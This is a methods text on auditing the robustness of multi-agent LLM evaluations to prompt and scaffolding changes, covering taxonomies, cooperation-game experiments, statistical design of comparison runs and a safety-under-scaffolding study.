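The Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations (TRAILS) lists possible changes. Ye and colleagues wrote it for simulations of human social behaviour and exclude systems built mainly to complete tasks, but most of its categories apply to any evaluation with several agents.

| Type | Dimension | Examples of what to change |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Representational format | Persona as prose or a table; replies as text or JSON |
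| Representation | Instruction hierarchy | Order of instructions; system message or user message |
| Representation | Linguistic framing | "Agent A" or "Alice"; neutral or moral description of a game |
| Representation | Context representation | The same history as a transcript or a list |
| Representation | Interaction sequencing | Which agent speaks first |
| Design | Model substrate | Model, temperature, random seed |
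| Design | Agent specification | Goals, beliefs, personality |
| Design | Internal state and cognition | Reasoning style; rules for updating beliefs |
| Design | Memory and temporality | Number of past rounds the agent can see; summarising |
| Design | Interaction protocol | Turn order, available actions, visibility |
| Design | Intervention design | Type and timing of a moderator's actions |
| Design | Environment structure | Who is connected to whom; institutional rules |
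| Design | Population and scale | Number and mix of agents |

Four of the six scaffolding parameters fall under both types, so an author has to classify each change rather than each parameter.

| Parameter | As a representation change | As a design change |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instruction hierarchy; linguistic framing | Agent specification; internal state and cognition |
| Persona | Representational format; linguistic framing | Agent specification |
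| Turn order | Interaction sequencing | Interaction protocol |
| Framework version | No category | No category |
| Decoding settings | None | Model substrate |
| Message format | Representational format; context representation | Memory and temporality, if the new format leaves something out |

Some of the placements in TRAILS are debatable. It lists turn order under both design and representation, but if later agents can read earlier messages, a new order is a design change because it changes what each agent knows when it acts. The debates run by Xu and colleagues show that this can have a large effect. TRAILS also treats showing the last three turns instead of the full history as a representation change, although this removes information. A useful test is to count a change as design if an agent could learn something from one version that it couldn't learn from the other.

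Framework version fits badly because an upgrade can change several things at once. A new release might reorder the default instructions, shorten long histories sooner and retry failed calls more often. An author who wants to test an upgrade can save the complete requests from both releases, compare them, and classify each difference. TRAILS also leaves out measurement and scoring, so the author has to add those settings to the list, such as how to treat unreadable replies.

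### The Social Simulation Audit Card

The Social Simulation Audit Card, from the same paper, is a procedure for turning such a list into a verdict on a claim. It has five steps:

1. State the claim, its purpose and how widely it should apply. Define what has to stay true, such as the direction of an effect or a score within a set tolerance.
2. Classify each change as representation or design, and as relevant or irrelevant to the context of the claim.
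3. Choose the changes, and register the baseline, alternatives, models, number of runs and criterion for keeping the claim before looking at any results. List the dimensions left untested.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect, and whether the claim met its criterion.
5. Give a verdict and limit the claim accordingly.

A change is context-relevant if it has a meaningful counterpart in human behaviour or social theory. In a simulation of social media, the number of like-minded people a user follows is relevant, while the layout of the user's profile in the prompt is not. For a benchmark about models rather than people, an author could instead ask whether the change corresponds to a real difference between the situations the claim covers.

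Relevance is separate from the distinction between representation and design. Ye and colleagues classify the framing of a game as a representation change but consider it relevant, because people also respond to framing. The distinction matters for the verdict:

- **Robust:** the claim meets its criterion under every change tested, with adequate coverage and precision.
- **Scope-limited:** the claim holds only under some of the relevant conditions.
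- **Implementation-sensitive:** an irrelevant choice substantially changes the conclusion.
- **Inconclusive:** the audit covers too little or is too imprecise to tell.

A change in results can be statistically significant without overturning a claim. If cooperation fell from 98% to 92%, for example, the drop could be significant, but the model would still usually cooperate.

The card sets no minimum number of changes. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier position paper from the team, argues that the amount of testing should depend on the claim. An exploratory finding needs a check that it doesn't come from a single prompt, seed or model. An explanation of why agents cooperate needs tests across personas, memory, interaction rules, environment and measurement. Policy advice needs the most testing,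 because readers may take simulated effects as predictions about the real world. Open-ended simulations also need more testing than games with fixed rules, because they involve more choices.

### Persona layout in a repeated game

To see how much such choices matter, Ye and colleagues had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other earned nothing. The team ran each condition 30 times and matched the runs across conditions by random seed.

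GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with a prose persona and 23.0% with a descriptive bulleted list, a fall of 75.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3). The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions of each setting, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Persona format | Framing of the game | Layout of the history |
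|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0* | 13.8* |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0* |

The three framings described the game in standard terms, as a choice between fairness and exploitation, or as a choice about risk. The histories were tables or narratives, with or without summary statistics. These changes usually had smaller effects than persona format, though DeepSeek was slightly more sensitive to framing than to persona format. The effect of history layout was 13.8 points for Gemini and 6.2 for GPT-5.2. Although Gemini's effect was not statistically significant, the experiment can't rule out a sizeable one.

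The prose and bulleted personas are worded slightly differently, so wording might explain some of the 75-point fall. Comparing the bullets with the table is a cleaner test of layout, because both contain the same four phrases and the table only adds labels such as "Goal" and "Style". GPT-5.2 cooperated 74 points more with the table than with the bullets, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 63 points more, so layout and labels clearly mattered for these two models. Gemini behaved almost identically with bullets and the table but cooperated about 36 points less with either than with prose, so wording may have mattered more for it.

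No layout is safe for every model, so an author can't avoid the problem by choosing a particular one. Ye and colleagues audited the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably in this game. They judged the claim implementation-sensitive because of the persona result, and treated the effect of framing as a reason to qualify it. They left the judgement on history layout open because it depends on how large a change the claim can tolerate.

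### Amplification through interaction

A cheaper way to test persona layout would be to have one model play against a simple program. Ye and colleagues checked whether this gives the same answer. They used four fixed opponents: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random, and one that cooperates first and then copies the model's previous move. They then compared two measures of sensitivity:

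S_fixed = the average, over the four fixed opponents, of the absolute change in cooperation rate

S_LLM = the absolute change in cooperation rate when two copies of the model play each other

A = S_LLM − S_fixed

A positive A means that the change of persona has a larger effect between two models than against fixed opponents, which the researchers call amplification. A negative A means a smaller effect, or attenuation. When GPT-5.2's persona changed from prose to bullets, cooperation changed by 0.271 on average against the fixed opponents and by 0.752 between two models:

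A = 0.752 − 0.271 = 0.481

The effect was also larger between two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 (A = 0.462) and of Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.287) than against fixed opponents. For DeepSeek V3.2 it was smaller (−0.088). Two changes to the same model can also give A different signs. Switching GPT-5.2's persona from prose to a table changed cooperation by 0.589 against fixed opponents but by only 0.012 between two models (A ≈ −0.58).

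Feedback is one plausible cause of amplification. If a new persona makes one agent defect, the other may defect in response, and cooperation can collapse. But A doesn't isolate feedback, because both agents receive the new persona in the two-model game and only one does against a fixed opponent. Changing the persona of just one agent in a pair would help separate feedback from the effect of changing both personas. Whatever the cause, an author can't use single-agent tests to decide which settings are safe to ignore in a multi-agent evaluation.

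Changing a parameter can also affect one outcome and leave another almost unchanged. In a second experiment, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation used a simulated social network for 15 rounds. When the researchers rewrote the agents' profiles from bullets to prose, GPT-5.2 agents made the same type of choice (post, repost, reply or stay silent) 99.7% of the time. But the share of their replies and reposts directed to agents with other opinions rose by 5.2 percentage points, and like-minded agents clustered together less. Counting only the types of action would not have revealed these changes.

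Ye and colleagues judged it inconclusive whether this simulation produces echo chambers. They had measured how strongly like-minded agents clustered but had not specified how much clustering counts as an echo chamber. More runs would not have solved this, which is a good reason to complete the card's first step before running anything.

### SILICA

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested more broadly how often such changes matter. His benchmark, SILICA, covers five kinds of game from experimental research: a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a set of bargaining games, a number-guessing game, and a naming game in which 24 agents try to agree on a shared name. He ran twelve open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) 9,115 times in total, changing one setting at a time.

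Representation changes significantly affected behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons (11%). These changes included swapping the order of two listed actions, giving agents names instead of letters, and changing the layout of the persona or history. Design changes significantly affected behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons (50%). These included a selfish persona, a shorter memory, a lower temperature and an instruction to reason step by step.

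Some representation effects were very large. Reversing the order in which the prompt listed two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points, from a baseline of 85%, and Llama-3.1's by 40 points. Phi-3 agents agreed on a name in 90% of runs when their persona was written as a sentence, but in none when the same persona was written as a table. Among the design changes, asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 points. An author might easily add that instruction to improve answers without expecting it to affect cooperation.

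The 63 non-significant comparisons behind the 11% figure don't show that those changes had no effect, because each changed condition had only ten runs per model, compared with 30 for the baseline. On the other hand, Bin Tareaf left out comparisons in which every run had the same outcome, and counting them as unaffected would lower the percentage. He also classified framing as a design change because it adds a moral judgement or a suggestion of risk, so the two counts would differ under TRAILS.

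SILICA also has a certification ladder for claims:

| Tier | Requirements |
|---|---|
| 1: exploratory | The finding holds at baseline in at least one model |
| 2: robust | It also keeps its direction in at least 80% of conditions in three or more model families, and doesn't reverse when the payoffs no longer favour the familiar human result |
| 3: transferable | It also matches human data in size as well as direction, and the transcripts fit the mechanism found in people |

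Only the finding that agents settle on a shared name reached tier 2, and nothing reached tier 3. A benchmark that makes no claim about people doesn't need tier 3. Tier 2 may be too lenient for a benchmark score, since an effect can keep its direction while its size changes enough to reverse a ranking. The analysis plan that Bin Tareaf deposited before the first run did not include the ladder, so readers can't confirm that he set its thresholds before seeing results.

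His changes also missed an important setting. Several models settled on a name almost at once, which he first took as a sign that they were not really negotiating. When he read the transcripts, he noticed that every agent had received the ten names in the same order, and that the program replaced an unreadable reply with the first name on the list. When he gave each agent its own random order, most of the models still agreed on a name, but five that had needed 50 interactions now needed 75 to 129. Authors should therefore read some baseline transcripts before choosing what to vary, because a general catalogue may not include the setting that matters most in their evaluation.

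### A rewording with no average effect

Other evidence suggests that ordinary rewording of a prompt may matter little on average. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open-weight models in six cooperation games, using a standard prompt and a reworded one. They scored behaviour from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the outcome expected if each player acts selfishly. The wording changed the average score by 0.007 (95% interval about 0 to 0.014). They concluded that surface wording had no credible effect and used one prompt for the rest of the study.

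This is good evidence against a large average effect, but individual models could still shift substantially, because the analysis estimated a single effect for all 41. Opposite shifts could cancel out, like those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 in Gringras's sycophancy test. The 41-model analysis also found almost no average effect (0.003) from asking models to reason step by step, but the same instruction nearly eliminated Qwen3-8B's cooperation in Bin Tareaf's experiment. The games differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show why a small average effect across many models can't guarantee a small effect on one of them.

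In *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how social norms emerge among agents, the effect of rewriting the system prompt depended on the model, with no consistent pattern across model families. Some of the alternative prompts also removed information about how cooperative an agent should be, so they were design changes as well as rewordings.

The kind of rewording also matters. Kumar and colleagues describe their change as the difference between "Now make your decision" and "Please make your decision now", but the alternative prompts in their appendix also reword the descriptions of the games. They did not test different persona layouts or reverse a list of actions. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports that agents in two social dilemmas followed a suggested value less when the prompt phrased it as a permission and more when it phrased it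 as an instruction. This wording affected the agents' decisions more than which model was used. Because a permission and an instruction mean different things, changing one to the other is closer to a design change than to a polite paraphrase.

Claims about the direction of an effect may also hold under changes that would alter a score. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tested how well models predict individual people's survey answers. Larger models and more detailed profiles both improved accuracy under three prompts and at temperatures of 0 and 0.6. The models answered alone, so this is only weak evidence about agents that respond to one another.

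### The strongest cases for variation

In evaluations that use personas, the case for requiring variation is strongest for persona layout. It produced large shifts in two independent studies, it is easy to change, and hardly any author would want a claim to depend on it. Authors should test at least two layouts with identical wording, so that any difference comes from the layout.

When agents choose from a list of actions, the order of the list deserves the same treatment. The evidence comes from a single study of fairly small models, but the remedy takes little effort and no extra runs. The scaffold can draw and record a random order for each run, so the author can check afterwards whether the order mattered.

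Turn order should also vary if agents act in sequence and the claim is about the group or the model rather than one particular order. Changing the order is a design change, so if scores differ, the claim may hold only for some orders, and the evaluation isn't necessarily at fault.

Whether to vary the system prompt depends on the claim. An author who says that a model will cooperate in deployment should test at least one substantially different prompt. Changes to instructions about how to reason, and to wording that praises or criticises an action, deserve priority over small paraphrases. An author who reports a score only for one published prompt can leave the prompt fixed.

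The evidence is weaker for the remaining parameters. Changing the layout of the history had smaller effects than changing the persona, but it is easy to test. Temperature is worth varying if the claim covers deployments with different temperature settings. No study discussed so far compares two releases of the same framework, so disclosing the version is enough unless the author upgrades during the project.

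These priorities could change with newer models. Ye and colleagues did not test any model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, and Bin Tareaf used only models that run on one consumer graphics card. Sensitivity differed greatly between the models they tested, so authors should check each new model instead of assuming that a more capable one will be more stable.

### An audit of the example evaluation

Suppose the example evaluation's author wants to claim that three agents running this model usually stay within a shared limit. Before the new runs, the author defines "usually" as at least 70% of runs in every condition. The scores below are invented, and the example assumes enough runs to estimate them precisely.

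| Change from the baseline | Type | Context-relevant? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | n/a | 80% |
| Persona as a short table | Representation | No | 77% |
| Limit stated before the rules | Representation | No | 82% |
| Same messages and withdrawals shown in a table | Representation | No | 79% |
| New random turn order in each round | Design | Yes | 75% |
| All agents act at once | Design | Yes | 56% |
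| A run with an unreadable reply counts as a failure | Scoring; outside TRAILS | No | 78% |

The table of past turns has to include the agents' messages as well as their withdrawals. Leaving out the messages would remove information and turn a representation change into a design change. Acting simultaneously is relevant because agents that share a resource may in practice have to decide without seeing one another's latest withdrawals.

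The claim meets its criterion in every condition except the one where all agents act at once, so the verdict is scope-limited. The author can claim that the agents usually stay within the limit when they take turns and can see earlier withdrawals. The card should also state that the audit covered one model and didn't test temperature or framework version.

If the score with the persona table had been 56%, the claim would have been implementation-sensitive. Restricting the claim to agents whose persona is written as a sentence would have made it accurate but nearly useless, since other developers have no reason to prefer that layout. If the author had run so few simultaneous games that the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%, the verdict on the broader claim would have been inconclusive.

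## Designing and analysing the comparison runs

After choosing which settings to vary, an author decides which combinations to run and how many times to run each. Suppose the example evaluation will compare three persona layouts (a sentence, a table and a bulleted list) and two versions of each of four other settings: turn order (fixed or random), message format (past turns as a transcript or a table), framework (the old release or the current one) and temperature (0.7 or 0).

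### Choosing the combinations

A full crossing runs every combination of settings, here 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 conditions. Changing one setting at a time takes seven conditions: the baseline, two other persona layouts, and one alternative for each of the other four settings. At 30 runs per condition, the full crossing takes 1,440 runs and changing one setting at a time takes 210.

Changing one parameter at a time can't detect interactions. If the baseline scores 80%, the persona table alone 77% and random turn order alone 75%, adding the effects predicts 72% for both changes together. The true score could be 50%, but the author wouldn't find out because this plan never tests that combination.

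In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 on/off combinations of five scaffold components. On questions that require facts from several documents, a small Llama model with tools alone scored 0.284 on a 0-to-1 accuracy measure. Adding instructions to reason step by step lowered the score to 0.217, and adding self-evaluation instead lowered it to 0.212. If these effects were additive, the score with both additions would be 0.145, but it was 0.271.

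Those figures came from a single random seed. Over ten seeds, the score predicted from the separate effects was 0.175 and the actual score was 0.220, making the interaction almost two thirds smaller than it was with one seed. Across all 32 combinations, a statistical model with no interactions also predicted left-out scores better than one with an interaction for every pair. An apparent interaction in a small experiment may therefore be mostly noise.

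A fractional design runs a selected part of the full crossing. For the four settings with two versions, the author can keep the eight combinations with an even number of changes from the baseline: the baseline, the six pairs of changes, and all four changes together. Running these eight with each persona layout takes 24 conditions. The author can estimate the average effect of each setting and check whether that effect depends on the persona layout.

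The eight combinations still cannot separate some of the other interactions. When turn order and message format are both changed or both unchanged, framework and temperature are also either both changed or both unchanged. In the remaining combinations, exactly one setting in each pair is changed. The author would therefore have to run some of the omitted combinations to tell an interaction between turn order and message format from one between framework and temperature. The effect of each single setting is also mixed with the three-way interaction among the other settings, which authors usually assume is small.

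| Plan | Conditions | Runs at 30 per condition | Runs for each version of a two-version setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 7 | 210 | 30 in each compared condition |
| Half of the crossing, with every persona | 24 | 720 | 360 |
| Full crossing | 48 | 1,440 | 720 |

Every run in a crossed design contributes to every comparison, so the author doesn't need 30 runs in each condition. Nine runs in each of the 24 conditions add up to 216, about as many as changing one setting at a time would take, but they provide 108 runs with each version of a two-version setting. This reduces the standard error of the difference between the two versions from about 10 percentage points to about 5. However, nine runs are too few to score any single condition, and the estimated effect is an average over the other settings instead of the effect at baseline.

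Changing one setting at a time is reasonable when the claim is about specific departures from a baseline. The author can add an eighth condition with all five settings changed. If its score is far from what the separate effects predict, some of the settings probably interact in a way worth investigating.

### The run as the unit of analysis

Thirty runs of the example evaluation contain 360 withdrawals, but they don't provide 360 independent pieces of evidence, because the agents respond to one another. Statisticians call it pseudoreplication to count such observations as independent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard formula for the resulting loss of information:

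design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of observations per run and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same run. With 12 withdrawals per run and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 6.5, so the 360 withdrawals give about as much information as 55 independent ones.

The simplest remedy is to summarise each run as one number and analyse those numbers, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends as a safe default. The example evaluation's main score already does this, since each run either stays within the limit or doesn't, but the problem returns if the author also reports the average withdrawal. Standard errors that allow for clustering are an alternative, but they tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters, so they would be unreliable with 30 runs.

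In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested whether copies of one model remain interchangeable after they interact. Eight copies received short briefs and talked in pairs for 30 rounds about how to divide a budget. They answered a personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget before and after the talks. Their answers shifted by about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies that received the same briefs but never talked.

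Talking to other agents may not be the main cause of the shift, because copies that wrote on their own, with the same number of model calls, showed about three quarters of it, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. A shift in the average also doesn't measure how strongly agents in the same run resemble one another. The stronger reason to treat each run as one observation is that its agents share a history.

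Zheng and colleagues used an exact permutation test to compare run averages. The p-value is the share of all possible ways of dividing the runs between two conditions that give a difference at least as large as the one observed. With three runs per condition, there are 20 divisions. Swapping the two conditions gives a difference of the same size, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, and no result can be significant at the 5% level. With four runs per condition, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

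### Calculating the number of runs

To compare two conditions with true scores p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of independent runs needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For scores of 80% and 75%,

n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

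| Baseline score | Other condition's score | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% | 70% | about 290 |
| 80% | 60% | about 80 |

With only 30 runs per condition, the author has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the score from 80% only if it drops to about 47% or lower. That is enough to find the largest effects of persona layout, but the author will usually miss a change of five or ten points.

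Papers on coding agents give much smaller numbers, but in them "run" often means a pass through a whole benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), these figures come from experiments on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Nine runs are therefore 4,500 attempts, so the figure of nine doesn't apply to single episodes of a multi-agent game.

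A claim about a minimum score needs a different calculation. In the example audit, the author wanted to show that agents stay within the limit in at least 70% of runs. If the true score with random turn order is 75%, the author would need about 500 runs in that condition for an 80% chance of ruling out a true score of 70% or less, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

### Pairing and scheduling runs

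Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. The author gives run 17 in every condition the same seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws. If each run starts with a randomly drawn stock of the resource, run 17 then has the same stock in every condition. When the author subtracts one result from the other, much of the variation due to lucky and unlucky starts cancels:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

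*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences when comparing models. If the correlation between paired runs were 0.3, distinguishing an 80% pass rate from 75% would take about 765 pairs, instead of 1,090 runs per condition without pairing. For pass/fail results, McNemar's test compares the number of pairs that changed from pass to fail with the number that changed from fail to pass.

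With a hosted model, the author's seed controls random draws in the evaluation code but not necessarily the provider's sampling. One different word early in a run can change everything the agents read later, so runs paired by seed may soon have little in common. In the example evaluation, all runs start from the same state and the baseline turn order is fixed, so a shared seed has nothing to match between them. The author should plan for independent runs unless a pilot shows a useful correlation between paired runs.

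Hosted models can change without notice, so the order of the runs matters too. If the author finishes all the baseline runs one week and starts the next condition the week after, a silent model update between them will look like an effect of the setting. Running the conditions in a mixed, random order spreads any update across all of them. For one of their secondary models, Zheng and colleagues requested "deepseek-chat" in the runs with interaction and "deepseek-v4-flash" in the runs without it, and they did not record the exact versions. Part of the difference between those two conditions could therefore come from a difference between models.

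The author can also run the baseline twice and treat the two sets as separate conditions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test, in which the true effect is known to be zero. If the two sets differ by much more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the procedure.

### Correcting for several tests

With six comparisons against the baseline, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, if no setting had any effect and the tests were independent. Holm's method limits this chance to 5% by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Achieving 80% power at the strictest threshold would require about 1,680 runs per condition instead of 1,090.

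The number of differences that remain significant after correction depends on which tests the author counts. Liu reports six comparisons of larger scaffolds with tools alone. The larger scaffold was significantly worse in five of them before Holm's correction and in four after it. But the table of ten-seed results includes ten such comparisons, and applying Holm's method to all ten would leave only two significant. Listing the planned comparisons before the first run prevents this ambiguity.

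### Showing that a setting makes little difference

Suppose 24 of 30 baseline runs stay within the limit, and 23 of 30 runs with the persona table do too. The difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 24 percentage points to a rise of about 18. The data can't rule out a large effect, so the author can't conclude that the persona table is harmless.

An equivalence test can support that conclusion. The author first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the claim. The usual method, TOST (two one-sided tests), tests separately whether the difference is above the lower margin and below the upper one. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margins. If both conditions have a true score of 80%, the author needs about 1,100 runs per condition for an 80% chance of demonstrating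 equivalence within 5 percentage points. A margin of 2 points requires about 6,850 runs per condition.

The author should choose the margin before seeing the results, because they can always find one wide enough afterwards. Showing that all six changes are harmless is even harder than showing that one is. If each test had an independent 80% chance of success, all six would succeed only about 26% of the time.

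A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. With enough data, an author might estimate a fall of 0.8 points precisely enough to conclude that it is real and smaller than the equivalence margin. Gringras found such a difference for two of the three scaffolds in *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

### Worked study: Safety Under Scaffolding

Gringras released this comparison of safety scores with and without scaffolds in March 2026 and revised it in October. Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses, scoring rules, main analysis and a 2-point equivalence margin with the Open Science Framework, a public repository.

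The design fully crossed six models, four ways of running them and 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals of safe or unsafe requests. In the direct condition, each model answered in one call. The three scaffolds were:

- ReAct, in which the model could reason and use simple tools over several steps;
- multi-agent, in which a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first could then revise;
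- map-reduce, in which the model split the question into parts, answered each part separately, and combined the answers.

Gringras collected 62,808 records and excluded 2,696, including 2,000 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered instead of Gemini 3 Pro. The analysis used the remaining 60,112.

| Condition | Responses scored as safe | Difference from direct (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | n/a |
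| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

ReAct and multi-agent were equivalent to direct questioning within 2 points. Map-reduce produced about one additional unsafe response for every 14 questions.

For some models, much of the map-reduce loss came from missing answer options. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, but the calls that answered the separate parts usually didn't receive the options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 91% of its loss, DeepSeek V3.2 66%, Mistral Large 2 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none. Restoring the options also changed the prompt in other ways, so these percentages are not exact measures of how much loss the missing options caused.

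A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 higher on truthfulness and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 lower on general knowledge. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and grading.

### What the averages hide

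Scaffolds explained 0.5% of the variation, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks, but a scaffold can still have an important effect. Individual answers are either safe or unsafe, so they vary a great deal whatever the scaffold. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, yet a rough calculation from the four averages in the table gives scaffolds a share of only about 0.4%. The large share for benchmarks is unsurprising, because each benchmark defines a safe answer differently and some are harder than others.

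Positive and negative effects on different benchmarks can also cancel out in the overall result. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the bias score by 7.6 points and raised the truthfulness score by 4.1. These changes partly offset each other, which helped keep the scaffold's overall effect to −0.8. When Gringras tested each benchmark separately, only 4 of the 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct questioning met the criterion for equivalence.

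The opposite shifts of Opus and Llama 4 on sycophancy cancel in the same way. Averaged over five models, map-reduce changed the score by only +0.4 points, where higher scores mean less sycophancy. The individual changes were:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
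| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |

Ignoring the signs, the average change was 8.9 points, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to any single model.

### Specification curves and the study's limits

Preregistration reduces the temptation to choose an analysis after seeing its result, but as *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out, it doesn't show whether another reasonable analysis would have led to the same conclusion. A specification curve shows this by repeating the analysis under many combinations of reasonable choices and plotting the results in order of size.

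Gringras's main curve has 18 versions, which combine three selections of benchmarks, three selections of models, and two ways of treating unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly reduced safety in all 18. The multi-agent scaffold had significant effects in 15 and ReAct in 12. A wider exploratory curve has 384 versions, and map-reduce significantly reduced safety in 233 of the 256 that include it.

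A specification curve tests only the choices its author thinks to include. In a side experiment, a faulty program read the word "I" at the start of some replies as answer option I. This widened the gap between two agent frameworks to 48 points, and the gap fell to 15 after Gringras corrected the program. The curve did not detect the error, which Gringras found by reading the raw replies.

The study also departed from its registered plan in several ways. Gringras lists these in a table that shows the plan next to what happened, so readers can judge the changes. One departure involved a scaffolding parameter. The plan allowed scaffolded models 2,048 output tokens per call, but a configuration error limited them to 1,024. Gringras also added a sixth model and replaced the planned statistical model.

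Gringras, the only author, built the evaluation pipeline largely with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Prompts and parsing rules developed with Opus might suit it better than the other models. When Opus's scores are excluded, the map-reduce loss falls from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the small effects of the other scaffolds are no longer significant. Excluding those scores can't correct every bias in a pipeline built with Opus, so an independent replication would be valuable.

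For multi-agent benchmarks, the most important limitation is that the agents never had to cooperate. They answered and reviewed single questions, and did not share a resource, negotiate or respond to each other over many rounds. The multi-agent scaffold's small average effect is therefore no reason to expect that turn order or personas have little effect in the example evaluation.

### What to print

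Authors should report the score, number of runs and confidence interval for every condition they ran, including any they abandoned, and explain why they abandoned it. If they report only a selection, readers can't tell whether the published conditions were typical or the most favourable.

Papers should report the range of scores across conditions alongside the mean. In the example audit, the baseline and the five changes that required new runs average 75% and range from 56% to 82%. The mean alone hides the 56% score, which occurred when all agents acted at once. It also depends on which conditions the author chose, and would rise to 79% without that one. Papers should also give the number of runs per condition, because chance alone can produce a wide range. If seven conditions all had a true score of 80% and 30 runs each, the highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 20 points.

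The analysis choices fit in a short statement. For one planned version of the example evaluation, it could read:

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Design | Baseline and six single changes; 1,100 runs per condition, in random order |
| Unit of analysis | The run |
| Pairing | None; the provider offers no seed |
| Main comparisons | Each change against the baseline, two-sided, at the 5% level |
| Correction | Holm's method over all six comparisons |
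| Equivalence margin | 5 points, chosen before the first run |
| Unreadable replies | One retry, then a withdrawal of zero; reanalysed with affected runs as failures |
| Exclusions | Number of runs and reason, for each condition |
| Changes to the plan | Each change, its date, and whether the author had seen any results |

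## Reporting cost with the score

Scaffolds can raise a score by using more tokens. A scaffold might retry failed attempts, take a majority vote over several answers, or have extra agents check the first agent's work, and each adds model calls. A score of 80% could come from one call per task or from fifty, so readers can't identify the method without knowing the budget. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit found that agent papers rarely report it.

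### Simple baselines against elaborate agents

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made an early case for controlling cost. They reran three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents (LDB, LATS and Reflexion) debug failed programs, search through alternative solutions, or write reflections on their mistakes. The team compared them with three much simpler methods:

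- Retry queries the same model up to five times at temperature 0, stopping when the program passes the example tests supplied with the problem.
- Warming does the same but gradually raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and switches to a more expensive one after each failure.

The warming baseline was about as accurate as the best complex agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its agent with any of these baselines on HumanEval, so researchers had credited planning and reflection with gains that simple retrying could match.

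This doesn't show that planning and reflection are useless. HumanEval problems are short and come with example tests, so a scaffold can simply retry when a test fails. Kapoor and colleagues accept that elaborate methods may help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

### The Pareto frontier

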